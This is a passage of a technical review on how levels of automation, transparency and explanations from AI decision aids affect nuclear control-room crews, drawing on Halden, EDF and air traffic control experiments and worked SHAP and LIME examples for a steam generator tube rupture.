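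The finding that more automation improves performance in routine work is well supported (p < 0.001). The finding that it worsens performance after a breakdown is less certain. Its p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and the more usual two-tailed test would double it to about 0.06. The results for workload and situation awareness were borderline even with one-tailed tests, and they conflicted across experiments. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, showed no difference in four and rose in two. Ranking also discards the size of each effect, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a very large one.

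The result most relevant to AI aids comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The team concluded that operators are much more vulnerable when automation selects actions for them, and that they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a return to manual control is a serious concern.

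That is sensible advice, but the −0.90 is much less solid than it looks. The meta-analysis team found the boundary after seeing the data, and its figures for the six experiments show that only two measured performance after a breakdown. Members of the team had also helped to run both of those experiments. The boundary is best treated as a strong hypothesis that each design team should test on its own aid. In a tube rupture, an aid crosses the boundary when it tells the crew to isolate steam generator B instead of displaying the evidence about all the steam generators.

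In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation also seemed to bring some benefit and some added risk. This undermines the popular compromise of choosing an intermediate level, since the pooled results showed none that minimised the trade-off. Idaho National Laboratory, in its report on a 2015 experiment, noted earlier research suggesting that such a level might do so, although many questions about situation awareness and workload remained open.

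### The Halden experiments

The strongest challenge to the lumberjack model comes from Norway's Halden project, which tests professional crews in simulated control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed an experiment Halden ran in 2002 for another purpose. Eight crews of three licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator. Each crew carried out procedures manually and with three increasing degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

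Each session began with a periodic test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open, much as at Three Mile Island. The crew was supposed to close a block valve in the same line. The experimenters then added a disturbance, such as an electrical failure or a leak, and finally an automatic reactor trip. Both brought the relief system into use again, so the stuck valve kept causing trouble. The scenario had four versions, with different valves and disturbances, which the experimenters assigned at random to the four degrees of automation.

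More automation had no statistically detectable effect on response time, on task performance as scored by plant experts, or on workload. Operators had better situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. This linear trend was significant (p = 0.01) and accounted for about 30% of the variation in the situation awareness scores. However, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning on four simulator studies, reports that operators' own ratings worsened as automation increased. They found it harder to cooperate with the system and felt more out of the loop, and both effects were clearly significant.

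Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The relief valve failed, but the procedure system did not, so the crews never had to cope with a failed aid.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators, after the scenario, how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' ratings supported the lumberjack model, yet Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
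- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning partly address the concern about sample size. They added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, if one existed. It could still have missed a smaller effect, which might matter in an accident.

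They also reject the idea that learning hid a difference between degrees of automation. After the first stuck valve, crews could have closed the block valve at once in every later scenario, but some never found this solution and others took very different times to apply it. They consider the questionnaire a practical way to avoid interrupting operators during an accident, and note that no measure of situation awareness has been properly validated for process control.

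For anyone designing an AI aid, the most damaging objection is about what failed in the Halden experiment. A stuck valve stopped the automation from going on to the next step, which was a realistic failure of the plant and the automation together. A procedure system that works properly may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and Halden's result is compatible with that. But the system never gave the crew false information, so the experiment cannot show how crews would handle an aid that identifies the wrong steam generator with high confidence.

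The meta-analysis covers that problem only slightly better. Its measure of performance after failure came from experiments in which the automation broke down completely and participants had to take over. It also included cases in which people followed wrong advice, but treated them as evidence of poor situation awareness.

### Two more studies from Halden

Halden's other work on the subject is harder to interpret. In 2009, crews supervised automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, a much larger task than following a procedure. The researchers looked for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, using performance scores, video, interviews and a button that a plant expert pressed whenever the crew seemed to have lost track. They identified 17 probable cases and had experts examine each one. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, the expected decline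 in performance did not appear. The study was exploratory and also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, so it provides little evidence about how a lower level of automation would have affected performance.

A study from 1998 shows why such comparisons are difficult. Experts designed six realistic accident scenarios and classified each as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification from simulator records by counting how often and how long automatic controllers and protections had acted. They could get almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on the formula they used. In a real plant, a change in automation usually changes the task as well, so a design team that compares two versions of an aid has to use the same scenario for both.

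### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference is that most of the pooled experiments used students. A student who has practised a laboratory task for a few hours has little experience to draw on when the automation stops. Licensed operators have years of training in how the plant behaves, work from procedures and have colleagues who may notice what they miss. Such expertise could plausibly protect a crew. The meta-analysis team looked for an effect of expertise and found none, but they had only a few expert samples and could easily have missed one.

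Experts have these problems too. Wickens and colleagues point out that aviation accident reports often cite them as potential causes, and airline pilots are as carefully selected and trained as nuclear operators. Accident reports can show that a problem occurs, but they leave out the flights on which automation prevented an accident, so they cannot show whether more automation makes crews perform worse overall.

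The tasks differ as well. In many laboratory experiments, the automation stops without a cause that participants could have discovered. Plant operators have alarms, trends and redundant instruments that help them work out what has happened. They also deal with several problems at once, which could keep them alert or distract them from the automation. Because the two lines of research differ in the people, the task and the kind of failure all at once, nobody can tell which difference explains the conflict between them.

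Small samples are a problem on both sides. Jamieson and Skraaning cite experiments from other fields, one of which had six participants and another three for each level of automation. In a third, with 20 air traffic controllers, the ranking method gives zero effect throughout. But the controllers did better with a reliable aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft, and there was a weak tendency (p = 0.14) for them to do worse with an unreliable aid than with none. Scoring that tendency as zero is consistent with the method, but it is not evidence that an unreliable aid does no harm.

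Halden's evidence is good enough to reject the lumberjack effect as a universal law that designers can apply without testing, but it doesn't justify assuming that trained crews will cope with any failure of the automation. According to NASA slides that restate the model, transparency can reduce the problems by supporting situation awareness, which would be another reason for results to vary between control rooms.

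### Experiments on automated procedures

Researchers have tested computerised procedures more directly on nuclear tasks than any other form of automation. An industry standard distinguishes three types. The first displays the written procedure on a screen. The second adds live plant readings and can check whether the conditions for a step are met. The third can also send commands to equipment. In a tube rupture, the first type would show the step "identify the ruptured steam generator", the second would also display the water levels and radiation readings beside it, and the third would also close the valves after the operator had identified steam generator B as the ruptured one.

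France's electricity company EDF hosted an experiment on procedure automation in 2002, in another full-scope simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning report in their slides that routine work became more efficient with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). The degree of automation had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure.

The results appear to show the benefit that the lumberjack model predicts, but not the cost. However, the experiment was very small. If it used a standard repeated-measures analysis, those figures imply three conditions and only six participants. The slides are also inconsistent about who took part, with a summary table listing licensed operators and the discussion of the experiment's limits describing the participants as mostly engineers. The participants worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use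 the computerised procedures.

Emergency procedures are a more demanding test than a periodic valve check, because the operator has to diagnose the accident while following the steps. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, compared emergency procedures at three levels of automation. They measured mental workload and situation awareness because digital control rooms have changed what operators do in an accident. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had each participant work through a simulated emergency procedure at two levels of automation. They were concerned that automation might reduce situation awareness as well as workload, and leave operators with too much or too little trust in the system.

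In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the NRC, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) varied the demands of the task as well as the level of automation, and examined workload, performance and trust. Varying both is useful because an aid that suits a quiet shift might be unhelpful minutes after a reactor trip. Hall and colleagues (2023) compared three types of computerised procedure in the Rancor Microworld, a simplified plant simulator. The simplification makes it practical to test more people, but it leaves out much of the other work that competes for a crew's attention.

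A computerised procedure takes the operator through steps that people wrote and approved in advance. If it displays a wrong reading, the crew can still see which step the reading belongs to and what that step is for. A learned aid that selects the procedure can make the more basic mistake of misidentifying the accident.

### From conventional automation to AI

The 18 pooled experiments, the Halden and EDF studies and the experiments on computerised procedures all tested conventional automation, not aids built on machine learning or language models. They are evidence about what happens when a machine takes over part of an operator's work, and applying them to AI requires judgement about how AI differs.

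An AI aid can take over a decision even if it formally only advises. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that aids meant to support a person's decision process often automate it unintentionally. The decision-maker then risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. Their paper reports no trial.

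AI also fails in different ways. Experiments have usually simulated failure as a sudden loss of the automation or a wrong output with no apparent cause. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) reviews three aviation events, criticises that practice and classifies failures more broadly. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sets out the full classification. The table below applies it to an AI aid during a tube rupture.

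| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example with an AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | A programming error, faulty hardware or lost power makes the automation's own output wrong or missing | The aid's computer stops and the display goes blank |
| Systemic | The automation does what its designers intended, but with bad inputs, against another automatic system, or outside the conditions it was designed for | A faulty radiation monitor leads the aid to name an intact steam generator |
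| Breakdown in interaction | The design hides what the automation is doing, misleads operators, blocks them or is too complex to use | The aid names B but doesn't show that it ignored two sensors |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People set the automation up wrongly, misunderstand it, or lack suitable training and policies | The crew believes that the aid also covers start-up |

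Skraaning uses the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX to explain the systemic class. The automation worked as designed, but it became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input, and the pilots' interaction with it then broke down. Testing only whether the software met its specification would have found nothing wrong.

Learned models probably make some of these failures more likely. The clearest case is automation that runs as designed but in conditions it was not designed for. Engineers write down the limits of a conventional controller, but often nobody has listed those of a learned model, which may answer as confidently outside its limits as within them. Hidden weaknesses in the logic are also harder to find, because engineers have no set of rules to read. For the same reason, operators have more trouble seeing how an aid works, and a language model's fluent sentences can make the aid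 seem more capable than it is.

Power loss and hardware failures are no more likely with AI than with other software, and they are the easiest failures for a crew to notice because a blank screen is obvious. A wrong sensor reading can affect either kind of system. A conventional display usually shows the reading itself, but a learned model may combine it with hundreds of others into a single diagnosis.

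The classes in this classification overlap. For example, an operator's mistaken belief about the aid could come from poor training, a confusing display or both. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a complementary scheme based on the distinction between skilled, rule-based and knowledge-based work. More importantly for designers, nobody has shown that operators respond differently to each class. Halden has started to investigate this in experiments, described by Skraaning, in which individual operators run a simulated small modular reactor while its automation hides failures, works against other automatic systems or continues towards its set goals without detecting that equipment has failed. The researchers want to find out how much such failures affect operators before they test ways to help.

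### Checks for a design team

The evidence is too mixed for a team to choose a level of automation from a table, so the team has to check how its own aid affects operators' performance. These checks are based on where the experiments agree, where they conflict and what they did not test.

- Compare the same crews with the aid working, with no aid, and with an aid that is wrong but plausible. Switching the aid off tests only the easiest failure. Use matched scenarios so that a harder accident doesn't pass for an effect of the aid.
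- Test a version that only arranges the evidence against one that also recommends an action. If the recommendation saves little time when it is right and costs a lot when it is wrong, leave it out.
- Include systemic failures. For a tube rupture aid, these might be a radiation monitor that reads too high, a leak during start-up, or a second fault that the aid never met in training.
- Make the first failure a surprise, and analyse it separately. Operators who have just seen the aid make one mistake will look for the next, as they might not after months of correct advice.
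- Measure routine performance as well as performance under failure, and find out what operators know *during* the accident, including whether they know the current state of the valves. If performance holds up but operators say that they felt out of the loop, as at Halden, investigate before accepting the design.
- Decide in advance how large a loss of performance would be unacceptable, for example two extra minutes to isolate the broken steam generator, and work out how many crews it would take to detect it. If the team cannot get that many, it should report the range of effects that its data still allow. A result of "no significant difference" from eight crews is not proof that the aid is harmless.

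## Working out which explanations operators need

A crew can catch a wrong but plausible diagnosis only if it has something to compare the diagnosis with. Designers can offer transparency, explanations, or both. Transparency is a continuous display of what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, while an explanation is an account of why an AI aid gave a particular output. In a tube rupture, transparency would let the operator see throughout the event which steam generators the aid is monitoring, that it has stopped using a failed radiation monitor, and that it is about to recommend a procedure. The explanation would appear with the diagnosis and show that the aid identified steam generator B because its level is rising with the feedwater shut off and radiation is high in its steam line.

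A design team should write these definitions into its specifications, because other fields use the words differently. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, call a model transparent if a person can inspect its workings directly, as with a decision tree. They reserve "explainability" for methods that account for the outputs of models that can't be inspected this way. A tool that is transparent in their sense can still be no help to a controller, for example if it only reveals the architecture of a neural network. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, note that in remote operation and computer networking, "transparent" technology works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it, which is nearly the opposite of what human factors engineers mean.

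### What the operator, the engineer and the regulator each need

Suppose the aid identifies steam generator B as leaking when the leak is in A. In the middle of the accident, the operator has minutes to decide whether to close B off. She needs evidence she can check on another instrument, presented in the terms she already uses at the panel, such as levels, pressures and valve positions.

The maintenance engineer starts work once the plant is stable. He wants to know what to repair, and he has the recorded data and perhaps a day to study it. A feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output, could help him a great deal, for instance by showing that the diagnosis was based mainly on one faulty radiation monitor.

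The regulator wants to know whether the same mistake could happen again, at this plant or another. To find out, it needs records that no operator would read during an accident, such as the software version, the training data, the test results, and a log of what the aid displayed and what the crew then did. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which lets operators understand and predict the automation, from traceability, which lets licence holders and regulators establish how and why it failed. Staff of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation have helped to write related principles for robots in hazardous places. Under these principles, as described in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a robot's autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible" and demonstrably trustworthy to operators.

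Software for producing feature attributions already exists, so a team can easily give operators the same explanations that engineers use. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of manufacturing, concludes that data scientists can interpret these scores but factory operators can rarely act on them. In one of its examples, the developers of a system that estimates workers' fatigue identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors. They built a dashboard with a running fatigue score, but it gave workers and schedulers no instructions. This conclusion is a judgement from another industry, not a controlled comparison. However, a control room operator who learns that pressuriser level contributed 0.31 to a diagnosis likewise doesn't know whether to close off B.

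### Endsley's account

The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed the three-part description of situation awareness as noticing, understanding and predicting, distinguishes transparency from explainability in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023). Transparency directly supports situation awareness by keeping operators up to date with what the AI is doing and is about to do. Explanations concern outputs the AI has already produced, and mainly improve operators' mental model, their lasting idea of how the aid works and where it fails. Operators then use that model to interpret what they see next time.

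Operators can build much of their mental model of the aid before an accident, in training or in a review after a shift. If an operator has learned in the simulator that the aid confuses A and B at low power, a reminder that power is low may be all she needs during a real event. Transparency has to be provided in real time, because information about the aid's current state is useful only while the aid is in that state.

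US military researchers have turned a similar idea into a design scheme, the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Designers add information in three levels: the automation's current and intended actions, then its reasoning, then its predictions and their uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues examined attempts to validate the model and found the evidence weak. Different teams had put different information at the same level, results for task performance and trust were inconsistent, and the few improvements in situation awareness were small. SAT is still a useful checklist of what an operator might want to see, but it doesn't help a design team decide which items a nuclear crew needs.

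### From the crew's decisions to the display

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory want the choice of explanations to start from the people who will use the system. *Human-Centered and Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (Hall et al., 2024) proposes human-centred AI, which combines machine learning with human-centred design and considers throughout how people will engage with the system. It discusses uses in existing plants and new reactor designs, and draws lessons from AI that plants have applied to work management. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants* (Mortenson et al., 2025) brings together approaches to explainability, ideas about trust, and human factors methods that could help designers build teams of people and AI. It also reviews regulation and identifies gaps in the research.

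These proposals set a sensible direction, but a planner organising next month's maintenance has far more time to read an explanation than an operator after a reactor trip. Research on control rooms also leaves open which explanations operators need. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, analysed 25 recent studies that dealt with situation awareness, trust or explainability. Only seven addressed explainability, and only 11 took a user-centred approach to assessment.

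A design team can work out its own requirements from the task analysis, the step-by-step account of what the crew must notice, decide and do.

1. Take one decision, such as which steam generator to close off.
2. Write down the question that the operator would ask at that point, in her own words. Experienced operators can supply these questions if the team pauses a simulator run and asks what they want to know.
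3. Work out how much time she has to answer it.
4. Write down the evidence that would settle the question and where it comes from. Evidence that doesn't depend on the aid is best.
5. Remove anything that could not change what the crew does.

For the third step, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful calculation from power grids. The "last time to decide" is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose steam generator B is forecast to be full in 40 minutes, and the crew needs 30 minutes to close it off, cool the reactor and lower its pressure. The crew then has 10 minutes to identify B. If the generator could fill five minutes sooner than forecast, the crew can count on only five minutes, and the team should design an explanation that lets the crew identify B in that time.

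The table applies the method to a full rupture.

| Operator's question | Decision that depends on it | Time available | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has failed? | Which procedure to use | The first minutes after the trip | Falling pressure and level in the reactor's cooling water, with rising radiation on the steam side |
| Which readings show it? | Whether to accept that B is the broken one | A brief look before closing B's valves | B's level rising with its feedwater shut off, and high radiation in its steam line but not the others |
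| What else could it be? | Whether to check further before closing B off | Until the last time to decide | Containment pressure and radiation for a leak inside the building, B's steam pressure for a steam leak, a second monitor for a failed instrument |
| How sure is the aid? | Whether to act now or get another measurement | Until the last time to decide | How often the aid was right in tests when it gave this confidence value |
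| Has it seen such a case before? | Whether to use the aid at all | Before the accident if possible, otherwise as soon as the diagnosis appears | Current power, temperature and equipment in service, compared with the conditions in training and testing |
| What happens if we wait? | How much more checking the crew can afford | Continuously, until the leak stops | The predicted time until B is full, including the shortest plausible time |

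The aid could answer the question about which readings show the fault by listing either the readings that a plant expert would use to confirm a tube rupture or the inputs that drove its own output. An operator who wants to know whether B is leaking needs the expert's list. The list of inputs helps her judge whether the aid reached its answer for a good reason, provided that the method for identifying those inputs is faithful to the model.

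Alternative diagnoses need just as much care, because two faults can occur together. In one simulator study for the NRC, crews faced a tube rupture and a stuck-open safety relief valve on the same steam generator. Steam escaping through the valve lowers the pressure in that steam generator, so the event also looks like a steam leak. A diagnostic aid that ranks single faults might present "tube rupture" and "steam leak" as competing diagnoses when both are correct. It would help the crew more to see any important readings that the leading diagnosis doesn't explain.

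Operators can answer some of these questions from the ordinary instruments, but those instruments don't show whether the developers' data included similar cases. The aid therefore has to display its limits automatically. A confidence value can't show these limits, since it may stay high in unfamiliar conditions. Even in familiar conditions, any record of the aid's accuracy will come almost entirely from simulated tube ruptures, because real ones are so rare.

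### Three experiments with licensed crews

The strongest evidence on automation transparency in nuclear control rooms comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators.

The first two experiments concerned automation of individual components. This automation included interlocks, which block unsafe actions; controllers, which regulate values such as temperature; and automatic programs, which switch groups of equipment on or off in a set order. It also included the limitations and protections that keep the plant within its operating and safety limits. The researchers showed this activity next to the components on the operators' displays, added separate displays for monitoring controllers and programs in detail, and gave verbal and visual messages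 about what the automation was doing.

The third experiment was the 2009 Halden study, in which automation carried out procedures for the whole plant, taking it from cold to half power. Two extra displays showed the step in progress, any alerts, the actions still to come, and past and current activities. Without these displays, operators had to work out from the plant's readings what the automation was doing.

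*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 transparency experiments and reports the direction of each result but not its size.

| Measure | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to plant disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of deviations, such as alarms | Better | Worse |
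| Reaching goals, such as completing a start-up sequence | Better | No difference |
| Workload as operators rated it | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in experiment 1, better in experiment 2 with one kind of message | No difference |

Operators also checked system information less often in the third experiment when they had the extra displays.

The situation awareness result in the second experiment is the most relevant to explanations. Operators rated their awareness higher when spoken messages covered both what equipment had failed and why, but not when the messages covered only what had failed. This gives some support to the idea that operators benefit from reasons as well as status. However, van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the self-rating scale used in the experiment measures people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself,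 so the spoken reasons may have improved operators' awareness or only their confidence in it.

### Why the benefit did not recur

One plausible reason is the position of the information. In the component experiments, much of it appeared beside the valve or pump concerned, where operators were already looking. The extra displays in the third experiment drew attention to the automation and perhaps away from the plant, which would explain why operators missed more deviations. Skraaning and colleagues later cited this experiment as showing that transparency can overload and distract operators. Distraction fits the results better than overload, since the operators reported no extra workload.

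The operators' task also changed. When automation handles individual components, the operator still runs the plant and can use its status to choose her next action. When automation runs the procedure, she mostly watches, and a list of completed steps gives her little to act on. She could read every step on that list and still miss a pump that isn't delivering water, because the list shows what the automation did, not how the plant responded.

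The third experiment was also a harder test of transparency. Jamieson and Skraaning note in their slides that the operators had no experience with automation that actively controlled a whole plant. The other factors the study varied could also have hidden a modest benefit. The three experiments can't separate these explanations, because the type of automation, the displays and the operators' role changed together.

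An AI agent that carries out procedures would resemble the automation in the third experiment more than it would a component controller. A vendor therefore can't cite the component results as evidence that operators can supervise its agent. A running log of the agent's actions is also weak evidence for that claim. The agent may be harder to follow than the automation in the experiment, whose steps came from procedures. A learned agent could choose a step that the crew doesn't expect, so the crew would need to know why it chose the step as well as what it did.

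The results suggest that the team could try marking each of the agent's actions beside the affected valve or pump, displaying the plant response that should follow, and drawing operators' attention if it doesn't occur. The agent could also announce its next important action early enough for the crew to stop it. Before closing B's valves, for example, it would show which steam generator it had chosen and which readings disagreed. Nobody has shown that these measures work for AI agents in a nuclear control room. A test should count the plant faults that operators miss and measure how well they understand the agent.

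Hiding the agent would be worse in most cases. Skraaning and colleagues describe how Boeing's designers considered a light that would warn 737 MAX pilots if the software that pushed the nose down had failed, but later merged it with another system's failure indicator. Pilots had no display of when the software was acting, and the flight crew manual and transition training didn't cover it. When they had to intervene, they didn't know enough about the software to do so. Invisible automation can be appropriate when people rarely need to intervene, as with electronic stability control, which corrects a car's skid without giving the driver an explanation.

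### Explanations for air traffic controllers

Cartocci and colleagues tested AI explanations more recently, though in air traffic control. They recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors, averaging 15 years' experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. Software searched for ways to keep aircraft apart and proposed the best solution it found. In one condition, controllers saw only the proposed routes and instructions. In the other, they also saw a heat map that marked in green where each aircraft could safely go and in red where it would come too close to another. The heat map thus addressed a question much like "what else could we do?"

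The researchers measured workload with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their index divides theta activity at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, by alpha activity further back, which tends to fall. The index was lower with the heat map (F(1,19) = 5.22, p = 0.034). The heat map accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation within individuals, but only 1.6% of the total variation because people differed so much from one another. Participants were also slightly more willing to use the software with the heat map (p = 0.048).

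The workload effect was about the same for experts and students, although a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Their opinions differed much more, with students generally preferring the heat map and experts ending up favouring the plain solution. The experts worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide important information, and concerns about tunnel vision also came up in the interviews. Participants considered the heat map more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

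The experts' preference therefore conflicts with their EEG results. Neither shows which display led to better decisions, because the study used EEG, questionnaires and interviews and did not score whether controllers chose a better solution or spotted a bad one. Lower workload could mean that the heat map made checking easier, or that people checked less. Each participant also contributed data from only one scenario per condition, after a warm-up. For nuclear designers, the study is a good reason to test explanations with experienced operators rather than rely on those operators' preferences.

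### When something simpler works better

The experts' complaint about lost time applies at least as strongly to a crew after a reactor trip. An explanation may also persuade operators without informing them, because a fluent reason for choosing B can sound just as convincing when B is intact.

Wider research gives some reassurance that transparency doesn't merely persuade people to accept advice. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged proposals from automation, often plans for uncrewed vehicles. In one study, participants given more transparency accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. Decisions were also more accurate in two others. If the information had merely persuaded people, they would have accepted more wrong proposals too. But participants in 12 of the 17 experiments in the review were not experts in the task,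 and in one study transparency slowed responses to proposals. If a nuclear team's own tests show that an explanation makes operators more likely to accept wrong advice, the team should remove it.

A trend display works better than an explanation when the operator's question is about the plant. If she can see ten minutes of water levels for every steam generator on one graph, she can notice B's level diverging from the others without having to read an explanation. The graph also stays useful if the aid is wrong, as long as it shows the raw readings.

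A confidence value helps when the crew is choosing between acting and checking further, but only if tests have shown that the number matches how often the aid is right. "B 60%, A 35%" lets the operator compare B with A, while a lone "93%" gives them nothing to compare. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study from outside nuclear power, found that confidence information did not bring the same improvement as transparency. If the plant is outside the conditions in which the team tested the aid, a plain warning should replace the number.

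Sometimes the crew needs no explanation at the time. A conventional reactor trip can act without one, and an operator with two minutes left shouldn't spend half that time reading. Earlier work that Cartocci and colleagues cite found that controllers valued explanations most when they disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision, and often didn't need them when its advice matched their expectations. Nuclear designers can likewise keep the detailed explanation available on request, but they should leave the supporting readings on display even when the aid's advice matches the crew's judgment, because both may be based on the same faulty radiation monitor. The aid should also record the full explanation every time, so that the engineer and the regulator can examine it later.

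## Producing the explanations and checking that they are true

An explanation can be clear, answer the operator's question and still misrepresent how the model reached its diagnosis. Most methods below calculate the explanation after the model has given its answer, and that calculation can go wrong even when the diagnosis is right. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A design team has to test the faithfulness of the explanations separately from the accuracy of the diagnoses.

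### Scoring each sensor with SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a popular method of feature attribution. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the sensor readings, and the payoff is the rise in the model's output above what it would give without them. The score of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

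*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when it has only the readings in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights the groups so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

Take a tube rupture classifier with two inputs, radiation on the steam side (*R*) and pressuriser level (*P*). The outputs are illustrative.

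| Readings available | Output for "tube rupture" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| *R* only | 0.60 |
| *P* only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Two inputs can arrive in two orders, so each score is the average of two changes:

- *R*: ½(0.60 − 0.05) + ½(0.95 − 0.25) = 0.625
- *P*: ½(0.25 − 0.05) + ½(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.275

The scores add up to 0.90, which is the full rise from 0.05 to 0.95. An operator would typically see them as two bars, with the radiation bar more than twice as long. Separately, the two readings raise the output by 0.55 and 0.20, for a total of 0.75. The remaining 0.15 appears only when the model has both readings. SHAP splits that 0.15 equally between them, so the chart doesn't show that the combination mattered.

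An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible group of inputs. Two inputs form four groups, but 391 inputs form more than 10<sup>117</sup>, so the software has to sample groups or use a shortcut that suits the type of model. Most models also can't run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with values from recorded data. How it does this affects the scores.

Even an exact score doesn't identify the cause of a fault. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) applied SHAP to reactor signals, some of which the researchers had falsified to imitate a cyberattack. The falsified signals had negative scores and the genuine ones had scores close to zero, which helped to locate the tampering. The researchers warn that an anomaly found this way is not necessarily an attack, and that someone still has to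 interpret it.

### What correlated sensors do to the scores

Nuclear plants measure each important quantity with several instruments. Suppose the classifier gets a second radiation monitor that always agrees with the first, so either reading is as good as both. The formula then gives 0.30 to each monitor and 0.30 to pressuriser level. With three identical monitors, each scores about 0.20 and pressuriser level scores 0.31.

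Pressuriser level now tops the list, although the plant and the diagnosis are the same as before. An operator could reasonably conclude that the aid relied mainly on pressuriser level, but the three monitors together still account for 0.59 of the 0.90.

These figures assume that the software fills in missing readings consistently with the readings it has. Some versions instead draw each missing value independently. They then run the model on impossible plant states, with one monitor high and its twin normal, where its output may be arbitrary. Independent filling has an advantage for the maintenance engineer, though, because a monitor that the model does not use scores zero. With consistent filling, an unused monitor gets a nonzero score merely because its readings match those of a monitor the model uses.

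For the operator, the simplest remedy is to score all the radiation monitors on one steam line as a single input. This restores the original values of 0.625 and 0.275. The display can then show the individual monitors underneath, so the operator can see whether they agree.

### Idaho's tool for circulating water pumps

Idaho National Laboratory's VIPER software uses a related method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many small changes to the current readings, records how the model's output responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the scores. They are valid only near the current readings, and they can vary with the size of the changes.

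*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how VIPER diagnoses the Salem plant's circulating water system, which removes heat from the steam leaving the turbine. The pumps draw water from a river, and grass, debris and marine life often foul the system. VIPER's users are maintenance engineers, not control room operators. Its models were trained on plant data recorded between 2009 and 2020, which is a strength because most nuclear diagnostic models are trained on simulator data.

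Three models diagnose each case: a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a support vector model and a neural network. In the four test cases the researchers show, the majority vote was right three times, and whichever model was most confident was right all four times. Four cases are too few to estimate accuracy, but two of them are informative about the explanations.

In one case, the forest and the neural network both correctly diagnosed a fault in a pump's diffuser but ranked the evidence differently. The forest relied most on a bearing temperature. The neural network gave its highest score to the differential temperature, which counted against a diffuser fault, but the other readings outweighed it. An engineer who looked only at the length of the bars would have misread the evidence.

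In the other case, the system was fouled. The neural network was right and the other two models were wrong, but all three scored the differential temperature highest. The top-ranked reading therefore did not help the engineer tell the correct diagnosis from the mistaken ones.

### Heat maps from neural networks

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affected a neural network's output. The basic version measures how much the output would change if each reading changed very slightly. This can fail when the network's confidence is already very high. If a high radiation reading has pushed the output to 0.999, a slightly higher or lower reading barely changes it, so the reading that determined the diagnosis may score near zero.

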